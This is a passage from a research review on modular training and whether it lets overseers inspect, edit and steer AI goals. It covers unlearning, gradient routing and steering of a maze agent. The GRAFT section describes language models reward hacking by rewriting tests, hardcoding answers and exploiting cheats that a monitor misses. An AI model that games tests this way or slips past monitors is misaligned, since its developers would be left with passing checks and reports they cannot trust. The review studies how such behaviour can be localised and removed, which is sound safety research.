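Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to be trained on to be as good at Spanish as this model is after the deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish this model was trained on. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million tokens (words or parts of words) of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns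 normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these are all very small models.

Shilov and colleagues also measured which parameters unlabelled examples would change. Spanish examples produced much larger relative updates than English ones in the designated parameters, as absorption predicts, but updates from the two languages were of similar size in the rest of the network. They used a model trained with perfect labels, so the result shows which parameters a mislabelled example would tend to update once a module exists. It is weaker evidence about whether the module would form from imperfect labels.

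Retraining tests whether a deletion removed knowledge or only hid it. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, routed the biology articles to a designated region, and deleted that region. They then retrained the model on biology until its loss matched that of a model with nothing removed. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. A model whose data had excluded only biology took 325 steps. After RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, retraining took only 50 steps.

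*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to a shared core. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers could switch each module on or off for different users.

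GRAM lets the trainer adjust how much knowledge leaks into the core. Virology data always updates the virology module, and it also updates the core with a probability the trainer chooses. A lower probability keeps the knowledge more separate, but the model learns the subject less well. In the experiment with these four subjects, the probability was 0.5, so about half the virology batches also updated the core.

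Roland and colleagues express performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On stories about a deadline, it scored 0.61 with their module off, compared with 0.65 for filtering those stories out of the training data. Both methods leave the model with some ability on the excluded topic, presumably because the stories have so much in common.

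GRAM performed similarly to filtering in the larger models, and the performance gap between kept and removed subjects widened as model size increased. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or compute could recover part of the removed knowledge, even from a filtered model.

### Removing a tendency to cheat

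A method that isolates a system's knowledge of virology might not isolate its goals. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, come closer to isolating goals by trying to isolate reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a test might rewrite the test so that any code passes.

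The GRAFT method adds two equal-sized sets of new units, called retain and forget, to a frozen pretrained model. A monitor checks each attempt for cheating. If it flags the attempt, only the forget units learn from it, at double strength. Otherwise, both sets learn from it. The model also trains on a separate task with only the retain units active, so that it still works after developers delete the forget units.

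In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles written as code. There were three ways to cheat, and the monitor could recognise only one. Penalising the attempts it flagged eliminated that kind of cheating, but the model learned another kind and used it about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the forget units were deleted and on 1.6% afterwards. The starting model had cheated on 4.7% and solved roughly 16 percentage points fewer puzzles honestly. Under GRAFT, the monitor never affects the reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

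Ngo, who suggested a similar plan, worried that the misbehaviour might spread through the network. Ward and colleagues found that it did when they trained both sets of units on everything. After they deleted one set, the remaining model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

The puzzle experiment doesn't test absorption, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor could not recognise never became common during GRAFT training. The model had already found an easy way to cheat and would have gained little from finding another. Six simpler tasks, with a model of 135 million parameters, provide better evidence about absorption. In one of them, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned extra reward for adding "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". In some of the six tasks, cheats that the monitor missed persisted throughout training,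 and deleting the forget units still suppressed them.

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When they told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The original model cheated on about 30% of them, as did a model trained only on honest examples. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. However, most methods produced low cheating rates when nobody asked the models to cheat. Each result also comes from a single training run.

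It is unclear how much absorption contributed. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak, because gradient sizes in exploratory experiments did not separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. They suggest another possible mechanism, which they call inoculation. If the forget units already make cheating likely, the model predicts an unlabelled example of cheating better, so the example causes a smaller update throughout the network.

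The forget units seem to have learned more than one way to cheat. On programming problems that the model had not trained on, it cheated 40% of the time with the forget units and 10% without them. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which was not possible in the training puzzles. But when Ward and colleagues tried five versions with prompts less like those used in training, the units hardly changed the rate of cheating in four of them.

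The method can also remove useful skills, because attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets of units. Some of those skills can end up in the forget units and be lost when those units are removed. And if a model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from.

### Giving experts a head start

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) used labels only in the early stages of training. They took language models with about a billion parameters and made four copies of every layer. The copies became experts in language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, a division modelled on networks in the human brain. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert.

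The curriculum has three stages:

1. GPT-4o assigns each sentence in 3,055 worked examples to an expert, and each expert trains on the sentences assigned to it.
2. The experts stay frozen while the routers learn from the same examples where to send each token.
3. The whole model trains on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and no restrictions on what each expert may learn.

The specialisation mostly survived the third stage, whereas in the matrix model of evolution, modules decayed once the goals stopped changing. A plausible reason is that the routers keep sending each kind of text to the expert that already handles it best, so further training reinforces the division. The specialisation might not last through a much longer run.

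To check whether the labels mattered, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained models with the same design but assigned the sentences to experts at random. With one base model, the specialised version averaged 38.7 on the benchmarks and the random version averaged 37.6. With the other, the averages were 36.3 and 33.6. Models with no experts averaged 37.7 and 35.8, so the gain over ordinary training was small.

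In the conference version of the paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) report that deleting an expert substantially lowers scores on benchmarks that need its specialty, and that deleting an irrelevant expert can even improve performance. In the 2025 version, deleting the expert that seemed least relevant to each benchmark raised the averages to 39.2 and 37.4. For two benchmarks in the conference version, they report the best score obtained by deleting at most one expert. Choosing the expert after seeing the scores probably makes the benefit look larger than it is.

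Users can change the style of the finished model's answers without further training by sending tokens to particular experts, for example to favour social reasoning over logic. The way the experts divide the work only partly matches their names. The early layers rely mainly on the language expert whatever the task, and mathematical word problems use both the logic and the world experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted tests that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. The tests found the language and logic experts but not the social one, and the researchers attribute this to having too few test examples.

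All four experts hold skills or knowledge, and none is dedicated to what the model is trying to achieve. A user who favours the social expert changes which skills the model relies on.

### One learner for each need

Designers can separate objectives by giving each one its own learner. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent with four needs, comparable to hunger or thirst. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource fell steadily, and it had to keep all four levels near a set point of 5.

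The modular agent had four networks, each of which estimated the future reward every move would bring for a different need. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Considering only two of the networks, suppose the hunger network estimates 3 for going left and 1 for going right, while the thirst network estimates 0 and 2.5. The totals are 3 for left and 3.5 for right, so the agent goes right. The comparison agent had a single network trained on one combined reward. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, and all the networks received the same information.

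The modular agent reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no deliberate exploration, whereas the single learner did better with a long initial period of random moves. Even when this period lasted only one step, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the hunger network learns about places it would not have chosen.

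Halfway through training, they fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept managing the other three, while the single learner did much worse and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this difference may come from how they combined the rewards. The single learner earned reward by reducing

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (5 - h_i)^4},$$

where $h_i$ is the level of resource $i$. Suppose one level is 1 away from its set point and the rest are where they should be. Correcting it reduces $D$ from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. With another level stuck at 20, the same correction reduces $D$ from about 225.002 to 225, for a reward of only 0.002. In the modular agent, the reward for correcting that level is still 1. The result therefore supports keeping the rewards separate, but it doesn't show that the learners need separate networks. A single network with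 four outputs, one for each reward, would help to settle this.

A longer version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), proposes that these advantages may explain why people have long been described as having "multiple selves".

The final choice depends on the sum of the networks' estimates, so a developer could weaken a drive by multiplying its estimates by a number between 0 and 1, or remove it by leaving them out. Few other designs make a drive so easy to find and change. But each network also has to learn separately where its resource is and how to get there, so removing a drive removes that skill too, as in the diamond and ghost experiment.

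### Imposed and emergent modules

The methods differ in how much labelling they need, what their design guarantees, and how learning can still cross from one part to another.

| Method | What trainers must supply | What the design guarantees | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | A set of objectives | Nothing about separate parts | Any objective can change any parameter |
| Selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | Labels for some of the data to isolate | Labelled data changes only the designated parameters | Unlabelled data can teach the same thing to the rest |
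| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | The subject of each batch | A subject's data never changes another subject's module | The core learns from a share of batches that the trainer sets |
| GRAFT, Ward and colleagues | A monitor that catches some of the cheating | Flagged attempts change only the forget units | Missed cheating can reach the retain units, and useful skills can reach the forget units |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, AlKhamissi and colleagues | Labelled sentences in 3,055 examples | Each expert starts out on its own kind of text | In the last stage, experts learn from whatever the routers send them |
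| One learner per need, Dulberg and colleagues | A separate reward for every need | Each network learns only from its own reward | Each need influences what the others experience |

The guarantee for selective gradient masking does not fully extend to the original form of gradient routing, which masks the gradients of activations. Shilov and colleagues point out that this masking still lets labelled data update some parameters outside the designated region.

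These guarantees cover which data can change a part of the network, but not what that part learns to do. The designated region can still rely on information from the rest of the network, and it can take on general work, as the virology units did. Even so, controlling updates is a stronger intervention than limiting connections between parts. Training updated both of Béna and Goodman's sparsely connected modules on every example, and the modules' functions overlapped.

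Imposed modules could also be combined with goal switching. The trainer sets the current objective, so no separate labeling would be needed. Each objective could have a small region that learns only while that objective applies, while the rest of the network learns under all of them. This would push the shared part toward learning skills that every goal needs. It might still learn separate ways of fetching keys and coins, much as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. In that case, swapping the small regions between goals would change which routine the agent uses, but it wouldn't show that the goals use the same skills.

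## Whether modules make a network easier to inspect, edit and steer

Modules help an overseer only if they make a network easier to inspect, edit or steer, and experiments can test for each benefit. For inspection, people or tools that know the modules should predict the network's behaviour in new situations better than they could after studying an undivided network with the same effort. For editing, changing one module should alter that module's function and little else. For steering, replacing the content of a goal module should make an agent pursue the new goal about as competently as it pursued the old one.

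Most of the relevant experiments made networks modular by penalising connections. These penalties add a term to the loss but leave the task unchanged, so they do not count as varying the objective. The experiments can therefore show what modules are useful for once a network has them, but not whether varying the objective would produce the same kind of modules.

### Tidier diagrams and better predictions

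Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which assigns every unit a position in space and penalises long connections. Leaving out a similar term for the units' thresholds, the loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w| ,$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the error on the task, $w$ is the weight of a connection, $d$ is its length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every 200 steps, training also swaps units within a layer if that shortens the wiring. A swap changes where the units sit but not what the network computes.

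On small problems this produces diagrams that are easy to read. One network trained to calculate $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$ split into separate halves, one for each output. Another learned to combine permutations of four objects, and only nine units in its input layer stayed active. Liu and colleagues say this agrees exactly with theory, because 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, can represent these permutations. But one of the nine units encodes whether a permutation is even or odd, which no entry of those matrices does, so the units don't correspond one-to-one with the entries.

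They judged most of these networks by eye. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method also helps an automated tool find circuits, small parts of a network that each do a particular job. To find units that detect closed loops, for example, the tool gives the network a 3 but replaces one unit's activation with that unit's activation for an 8. If the output moves towards the output for an 8, that unit probably matters. The tool forms the circuit from the highest-scoring units in each layer.

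Nainani trained five fully connected networks on MNIST, one with each method, and measured how far each circuit's output was from the whole network's (lower is better).

| Training | Loops (3 and 8) | Straight lines (9 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| Penalty on weight size only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| Weight size, with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
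| Weight size and connection length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| All three (brain-inspired modular training) | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

The full method did best on both tasks, but the ordinary penalty on weight size alone accounts for about 86% of the improvement for loops and 99% for straight lines. That penalty makes a network sparse without encouraging modules. For straight lines, the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. The margins of error were calculated only by resampling images, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

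The practical gains were small too. The loop circuit from the modular network distinguished 3s from 8s with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the circuit from the network with only the weight-size penalty. Finding the circuit took 93.8 seconds in the modular network and 95.4 seconds in the network with no penalty. The test also does not establish that the circuit detects loops, since any other difference between 3s and 8s could have led the tool to the same units. Nainani warns that squeezing a network into fewer connections may make each unit respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which would make a small circuit harder to understand.

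A penalty can also target the boundaries between modules directly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the units into equal groups before training. They then rewarded the network for a high

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside groups}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}} .$$

The researchers chose the groups arbitrarily, so they set the boundaries but not what each group would do. When they used a clustering algorithm to split an ordinary image classifier into two groups, $C$ was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

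One study measured interpretability by deleting every connection that a network did not need to recognise a given class. The remaining circuits in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had on average 61% more parameters than those in a modular one. Smaller circuits leave less to read, but size is only a proxy for how well people understand them. In another experiment, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned modular addition perfectly with all its weight inside the modules, and appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network. The modules made the calculation easier to search for, but a reader would still have to work out the same algorithm.

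The clearest case of inspection predicting behaviour comes from *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, which used a connection cost to train an agent to play the video game Pong. The trained network had strong connections from the input that gave the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could use the opponent's position as a guide to the ball's, and would probably play badly against an opponent with a different strategy. Removing that input and retraining the agent caused only a minor loss of performance. However, earlier work had already found this flaw, and the Pong network had just one module, so the flaw was visible because the network was sparse, not because it was divided into parts.

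### Changing one module at a time

A module that stands out in a network's diagram may not have a function of its own. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, and its diagram showed three parallel modules. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence, and the network needs all three. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the remaining two should still have produced it. An editor could not change one module without disturbing everything the network does.

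For each of four groups of units, Golechha and colleagues switched off the other three to test whether the group was sufficient for recognising a class, then switched off only that group to test whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The group that mainly recognised ships also helped with airplanes and birds, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a shared pointed front. These results are better evidence of functional modularity than circuit size is, though the groups did not correspond to categories that anyone had chosen.

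They also fine-tuned GPT2-small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. In the ordinary version, about 30% of the predictions tested needed all four groups, compared with about 1% in the modular version. An editor would have fewer places to look for the source of a prediction, but this measure doesn't show what any group does.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* ran the most thorough editing test, on grid-world agents whose networks had just two hidden layers of 32 units each. It found modules automatically by looking for a grouping with a high Q, then merging neighbouring groups when that improved isolation and agreement with the units' activity. It then changed one module's parameters and recorded the agent's behaviour over 10,000 episodes.

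Setting every parameter in a module to −50 effectively disabled it. Disabling one module cut an agent's up and down moves by 95%, and in a three-dimensional world, disabling another cut forward and backward moves by 83%. With a module disabled, agents that had to avoid moving obstacles reached the goal less often, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules could evidently still produce sensible actions.

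Disabling a module mostly stopped the agent from moving in certain directions, whereas reversing the signs of the module's parameters made the agent move the wrong way. In one agent that had to reach a key, up and down moves originally ended in success 37 times for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. A test that only deletes modules could therefore underestimate the harm a bad edit might do.

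These modules pass much of the editing test, but they control directions of movement rather than goals. The key task is more relevant to goals because it has two keys and an input, the goal cue, that specifies which one the agent should reach. At every strength of the connection cost, both movement modules used this cue, and no separate part processed it first. Redirecting the agent from inside the network would therefore require changing how both modules respond to the cue.

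### Finding a fact and changing it

Locating a function and knowing how to change it may be less closely related than they seem. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared locating facts with editing them, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing locates the activations that carry a fact. For example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The next step is to restore the original activations at one point in the network, keeping the noise everywhere else. If the probability recovers, those activations must carry information about the fact.

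Hase and colleagues then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If edits work best where a fact is stored, they should have succeeded most at the layers with the strongest tracing results. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

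They also tried four other versions of the editing problem. In the one designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results did help predict editing success. But always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

This could happen, for example, if an edit overrides a stored fact without replacing it. Each layer of a language model adds its contribution to a running total. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes another layer add 5 to the score for "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the layer that stored the original fact has not changed.

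*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. Before an edit, a model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and an association with South Africa first appeared among its ten most likely words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the model answered "Germany", which was already its most likely word by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Similarly, after an edit to a model's goal, the old goal could still be present and reappear wherever the edit has less effect.

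Conversely, a successful edit may not show where something is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to those activations. When Wang and Veitch repeated this on random sets of 16 heads, it often had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that the selected heads were special.

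They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing a random set often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched full fine-tuning when edited, and none of the five was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. An experimenter who had tried only one of those five might have concluded that it was the model's truthfulness module. Anyone claiming to have found a goal module therefore needs a control in which equally strong edits target other parts of the network.

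Some researchers still use location to guide edits. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that finding the mechanism behind a piece of knowledge can make edits more robust. Another approach is to build a network that stores each fact in an identifiable place. The model in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reads facts from a memory divided into experts. For the facts measured, the main expert had 93–98% of the weight, and interfering with a different expert left the model's recall intact.

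The same study also checked whether the model uses the same expert when a fact is one step in a longer question. If it used a different one, an edit could correct the answer to a simple question but leave the model reasoning from the old fact in longer ones. The study doesn't claim that the other parameters hold no related information, but it suggests that knowing where a fact is stored helps more with editing when the network is designed to keep each fact in one place and make the rest of the network read it from there. Gradient routing has a similar appeal because the trainer chooses the place in advance.

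Facts are also easier to edit than goals. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers favour studying facts because each has a clear subject, relation and object, and that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of learning. An editor can change "The Space Needle is in Seattle" by replacing "Seattle" with another city, but an agent's preference for keys over coins may depend on the distance to each, any obstacles, and the situations it was trained on.

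### Moving the target of an ordinary agent

Steering doesn't necessarily require special training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes diverged, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

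A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. To test whether these 11 affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mainly convey the cheese's location, with some influence from other features of the maze.

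The researchers could then redirect the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Their score was the agent's average probability, per step, of moving along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. The researchers had more difficulty sending the agent to squares far from its usual route to the top right.

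They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when added, which drew the agent towards the corner. An overseer could therefore not use either vector to both strengthen and weaken a goal.

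This is impressive control over an agent that wasn't trained to be modular, and it raises the standard that modular training has to beat. But it isn't clear that these edits changed the agent's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the agent from seeing the cheese, and the single-activation edit could likewise be making the agent perceive cheese somewhere else. On that reading, the edits changed the agent's information about where the cheese is and left its goal the same. It isn't obvious that any edit to these channels would make the agent seek coins instead of cheese, as replacing the content of a goal module should.

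Their results also show why editing one module may not be enough to control an agent. The agent's network represented the location of the cheese in several places, and it had at least two goals whose influence depended on the maze. Editing the 11 channels left the other representations unchanged, and these could still make the agent move towards the real cheese. Some of these representations may also lie in subspaces of the kind that Saha and colleagues found, which a search through individual channels would miss.

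### Comparing varied-goal and fixed-goal agents

Testing the whole proposal would require agents whose goals varied by different amounts during training but who end up equally skilled. All the agents could share the same network design and move around small worlds containing keys, coins, gems and locked doors. Fixed-goal agents would earn reward only for reaching keys. Varied-goal agents would train under many different rules about which objects earn reward, without being told which rule applied. The experimenter would hold back some rules for later tests. Half the agents in each group would also be penalized for connections in their networks, to show whether any benefit came from the varied goals, the penalty or the combination.

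It is hard to make the agents equally skilled because the varied-goal agents get less practice with keys. One solution is to train every agent on keys last, stopping each one when it reaches a set success rate, such as 95%. This last stage should be short, because modules may decay once the goal stops changing. The experimenter should also measure how quickly the agents reach keys in unfamiliar worlds, in case two agents with the same success rate differ in navigation skill.

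Swapping goals requires a coin-seeking version of each agent. Agents trained from different random starting weights are unsuitable as donors, because the unit that does a job in one may sit in a different place in the other. The experimenter should instead copy each finished agent and train the copy on coins. The next step is to look for the smallest set of parameters that transfers the goal when moved from the coin-seeking copy to the original. In worlds with one key and one coin, let $p$ be the share of episodes in which an agent reaches the coin first. The transfer score is

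$$T = \frac{p_{\text{swapped}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{copy}} - p_{\text{original}}} .$$

If the original goes to the coin first in 10% of episodes, the copy in 90% and the swapped agent in 74%, then $T$ is 0.8. The main result would be the share of parameters needed to reach a high $T$, such as 0.9, in worlds not used in the search. The experimenter should compare these parameters with random sets of the same size, and also train each random set to redirect the agent, as Wang and Veitch did with random heads.

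A small set that transfers one goal might work only for the switch from keys to coins. To check this, the experimenter could freeze everything else and train the same set on gems, then on the rules held back earlier. If the set holds goals in general, the agent should learn each new goal quickly without losing its other skills. If each goal needs a different set, the network has no single goal module, even if each set is small.

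Adding locked doors would help with the problem that the maze experiment left open. Suppose the agents have learned to open doors with keys while pursuing other objects, and the only coin is now behind a locked door. An agent that now pursues coins should still pick up the key and use it. If the swap has merely stopped the agent from detecting keys, the agent will get stuck at the door. Fixed-goal agents would also need practice with doors, perhaps by having to use one key to reach another. Otherwise, the test would measure a difference in skills.

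To test removal, the experimenter would disable the set and see whether the agent loses its preference for keys. The agent might also seem to lose its navigation skills, because it has no goal to navigate toward. Retraining only the disabled set on a new goal would show whether those skills are lost or merely unused. If they are intact, the agent should learn the new goal much faster than an agent trained from scratch. The experimenter should also check whether the preference for keys returns when the agent trains on something unrelated.

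Inspection should be tested before anyone edits the network. One team would examine the suspected goal module and predict which of two objects the agent will reach first, for pairs not yet tried. Another would make the same predictions from the agent's past behaviour alone. Past behaviour already predicted the choices of Brown and Young's agents well, so the first team would have little room to do better on similar pairs. A more useful comparison would include unfamiliar situations in which past behaviour is a poor guide, as when the cheese was moved away from the top-right corner.

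The experiment would need many agents in each group, since modules can differ between training runs. If varied-goal agents needed a much smaller set of parameters than fixed-goal agents, and the same set also worked for new goals, that would be good evidence for the proposal. If the advantage appeared only in agents trained with a penalty on connections, the penalty might be its main cause. If fixed-goal agents did just as well, developers could look for goals in ordinary networks and would not need to vary the objective.

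## When the modules do not match the goals overseers care about

Suppose changing a small set of parameters makes an agent seek coins instead of keys. Those parameters must encode whatever distinguishes the two goals, but they need not encode everything else the agent pursues. Varying the training objective pushes a network to separate only what varies, and the motives that worry overseers may be ones that every objective rewarded.

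### What every objective rewards

Write the reward under objective $k$ as

$$R_k = R_0 + a_k\cdot\varphi .$$

Here $\varphi$ lists the features whose value the trainers vary, $a_k$ gives the worth of each feature under objective $k$, and $R_0$ is whatever all the objectives reward alike. The difference between two rewards is

$$R_j - R_k = (a_j - a_k)\cdot\varphi ,$$

which does not contain $R_0$. The same is true of the gradient just after a switch. If training has settled on objective $k$, so that no small change in the parameters would raise the expected reward, the first gradient under objective $j$ is

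$$\nabla E[R_j] = (a_j - a_k)\cdot\nabla E[\varphi].$$

It moves only parameters that affect the varied features.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for fetching a key of the colour its trainers currently want, which alternates between red and blue. It also earns 0.2 points for every step it saves out of a limit of 20. It can reach the key in 12 steps along a path or in 6 steps across a flower bed. The path earns 11.6 points in total and the flower bed 12.8, whichever colour is wanted. The agent therefore learns to trample the flowers under both objectives, because switching the colour doesn't change the shortcut's 1.2-point advantage.

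Colour may well end up in its own module here, but haste might not. Haste could consist of many small habits within the agent's navigation skills, such as cutting corners and ignoring what is underfoot. These habits all help with both colours, so switching between colours creates no direct pressure to gather them in one module.

Switching might still separate haste from colour. If learning a new colour disturbs the agent's speed, $R_0$ will push the speed back, so a network that can change one without the other should recover sooner. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulated gene networks, the genes that kept the same state tended to form a separate module from those that changed. But haste and route-finding both stay the same, so an overseer would find them together in one module, along with everything else except colour.

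Even the desire for keys may be on the wrong side. The reward for a red key can be split into two parts:

$$10\,r = 5(r+b) + 5(r-b),$$

where $r$ and $b$ are 1 if the agent fetches a red or a blue key and 0 otherwise. For a blue key, the sign of the last term flips. Both objectives contain $5(r+b)$, a reward for fetching keys of either colour, so this term really belongs to $R_0$. Only the preference for one colour over the other varies. Overseers could learn to redirect the agent from red keys to blue ones and still have no way to make it stop wanting keys.

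A penalty on connections might still separate haste from the agent's skills. Clune and colleagues used such a penalty to get modules under a goal that never changed. Changing the environment might also help. For example, if the agent could see a clock and speed mattered only near a deadline, a compact signal for urgency would be useful.

Trainers could also vary the speed bonus, which would move haste from $R_0$ into $\varphi$. Changing the value of all keys from 10 points to 1 would have a similar effect when speed and keys conflict, because it changes their relative worth. But trainers can vary only the motives they have thought of, and some are awkward to vary. If every objective rewards answers that human raters like, pleasing the raters is part of $R_0$, and removing it would mean sometimes rewarding answers they dislike.

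A network could have clear modules and still mislead its overseers in four ways. The modules might correspond to tasks or types of input instead of goals. A module might track something that merely coincided with the goal during training. An important motive might be in the part of the network that all the objectives share. Or a module might be labelled correctly while other parts of the network influence behaviour without going through it.

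### Modules that follow words, topics and formats

Mixture-of-experts language models, whose routers send each token to a few of the available experts, provide the most evidence about which divisions form when nobody assigns them. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, and they usually train the whole model to predict varied text. The evidence therefore concerns varied inputs rather than varied objectives, but it does show how a network divides work among built-in modules.

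Early reports differed on whether experts specialise by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, found no obvious assignment of experts to topics, although indentation in computer code consistently went to the same experts. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts per layer, many of which were used unusually often or unusually rarely for particular domains. One expert in the first layer processed scientific papers almost exclusively. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts may be more alike because its developers built them from an earlier model.

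More recent work has looked for finer divisions. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts. They concluded that experts mostly perform narrow tasks, such as completing the endings of chemical names or closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. They tested 30 of the labels on new sentences. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of the sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert.

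In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found less unity within each expert. They broke the model's activations into fine-grained features and sorted these into about 50 groups by meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. In gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 if they were assigned at random and one if the expert had a single coherent subject. One group is a very strict standard, since a broad subject such as medicine could span several groups. The comparison with chance is more informative, and suggests experts have some thematic unity but also cover a lot of unrelated material.

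These findings conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues wrote each label from the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most, so a label may describe an expert's most distinctive work and leave out the rest, which could matter more to an overseer.

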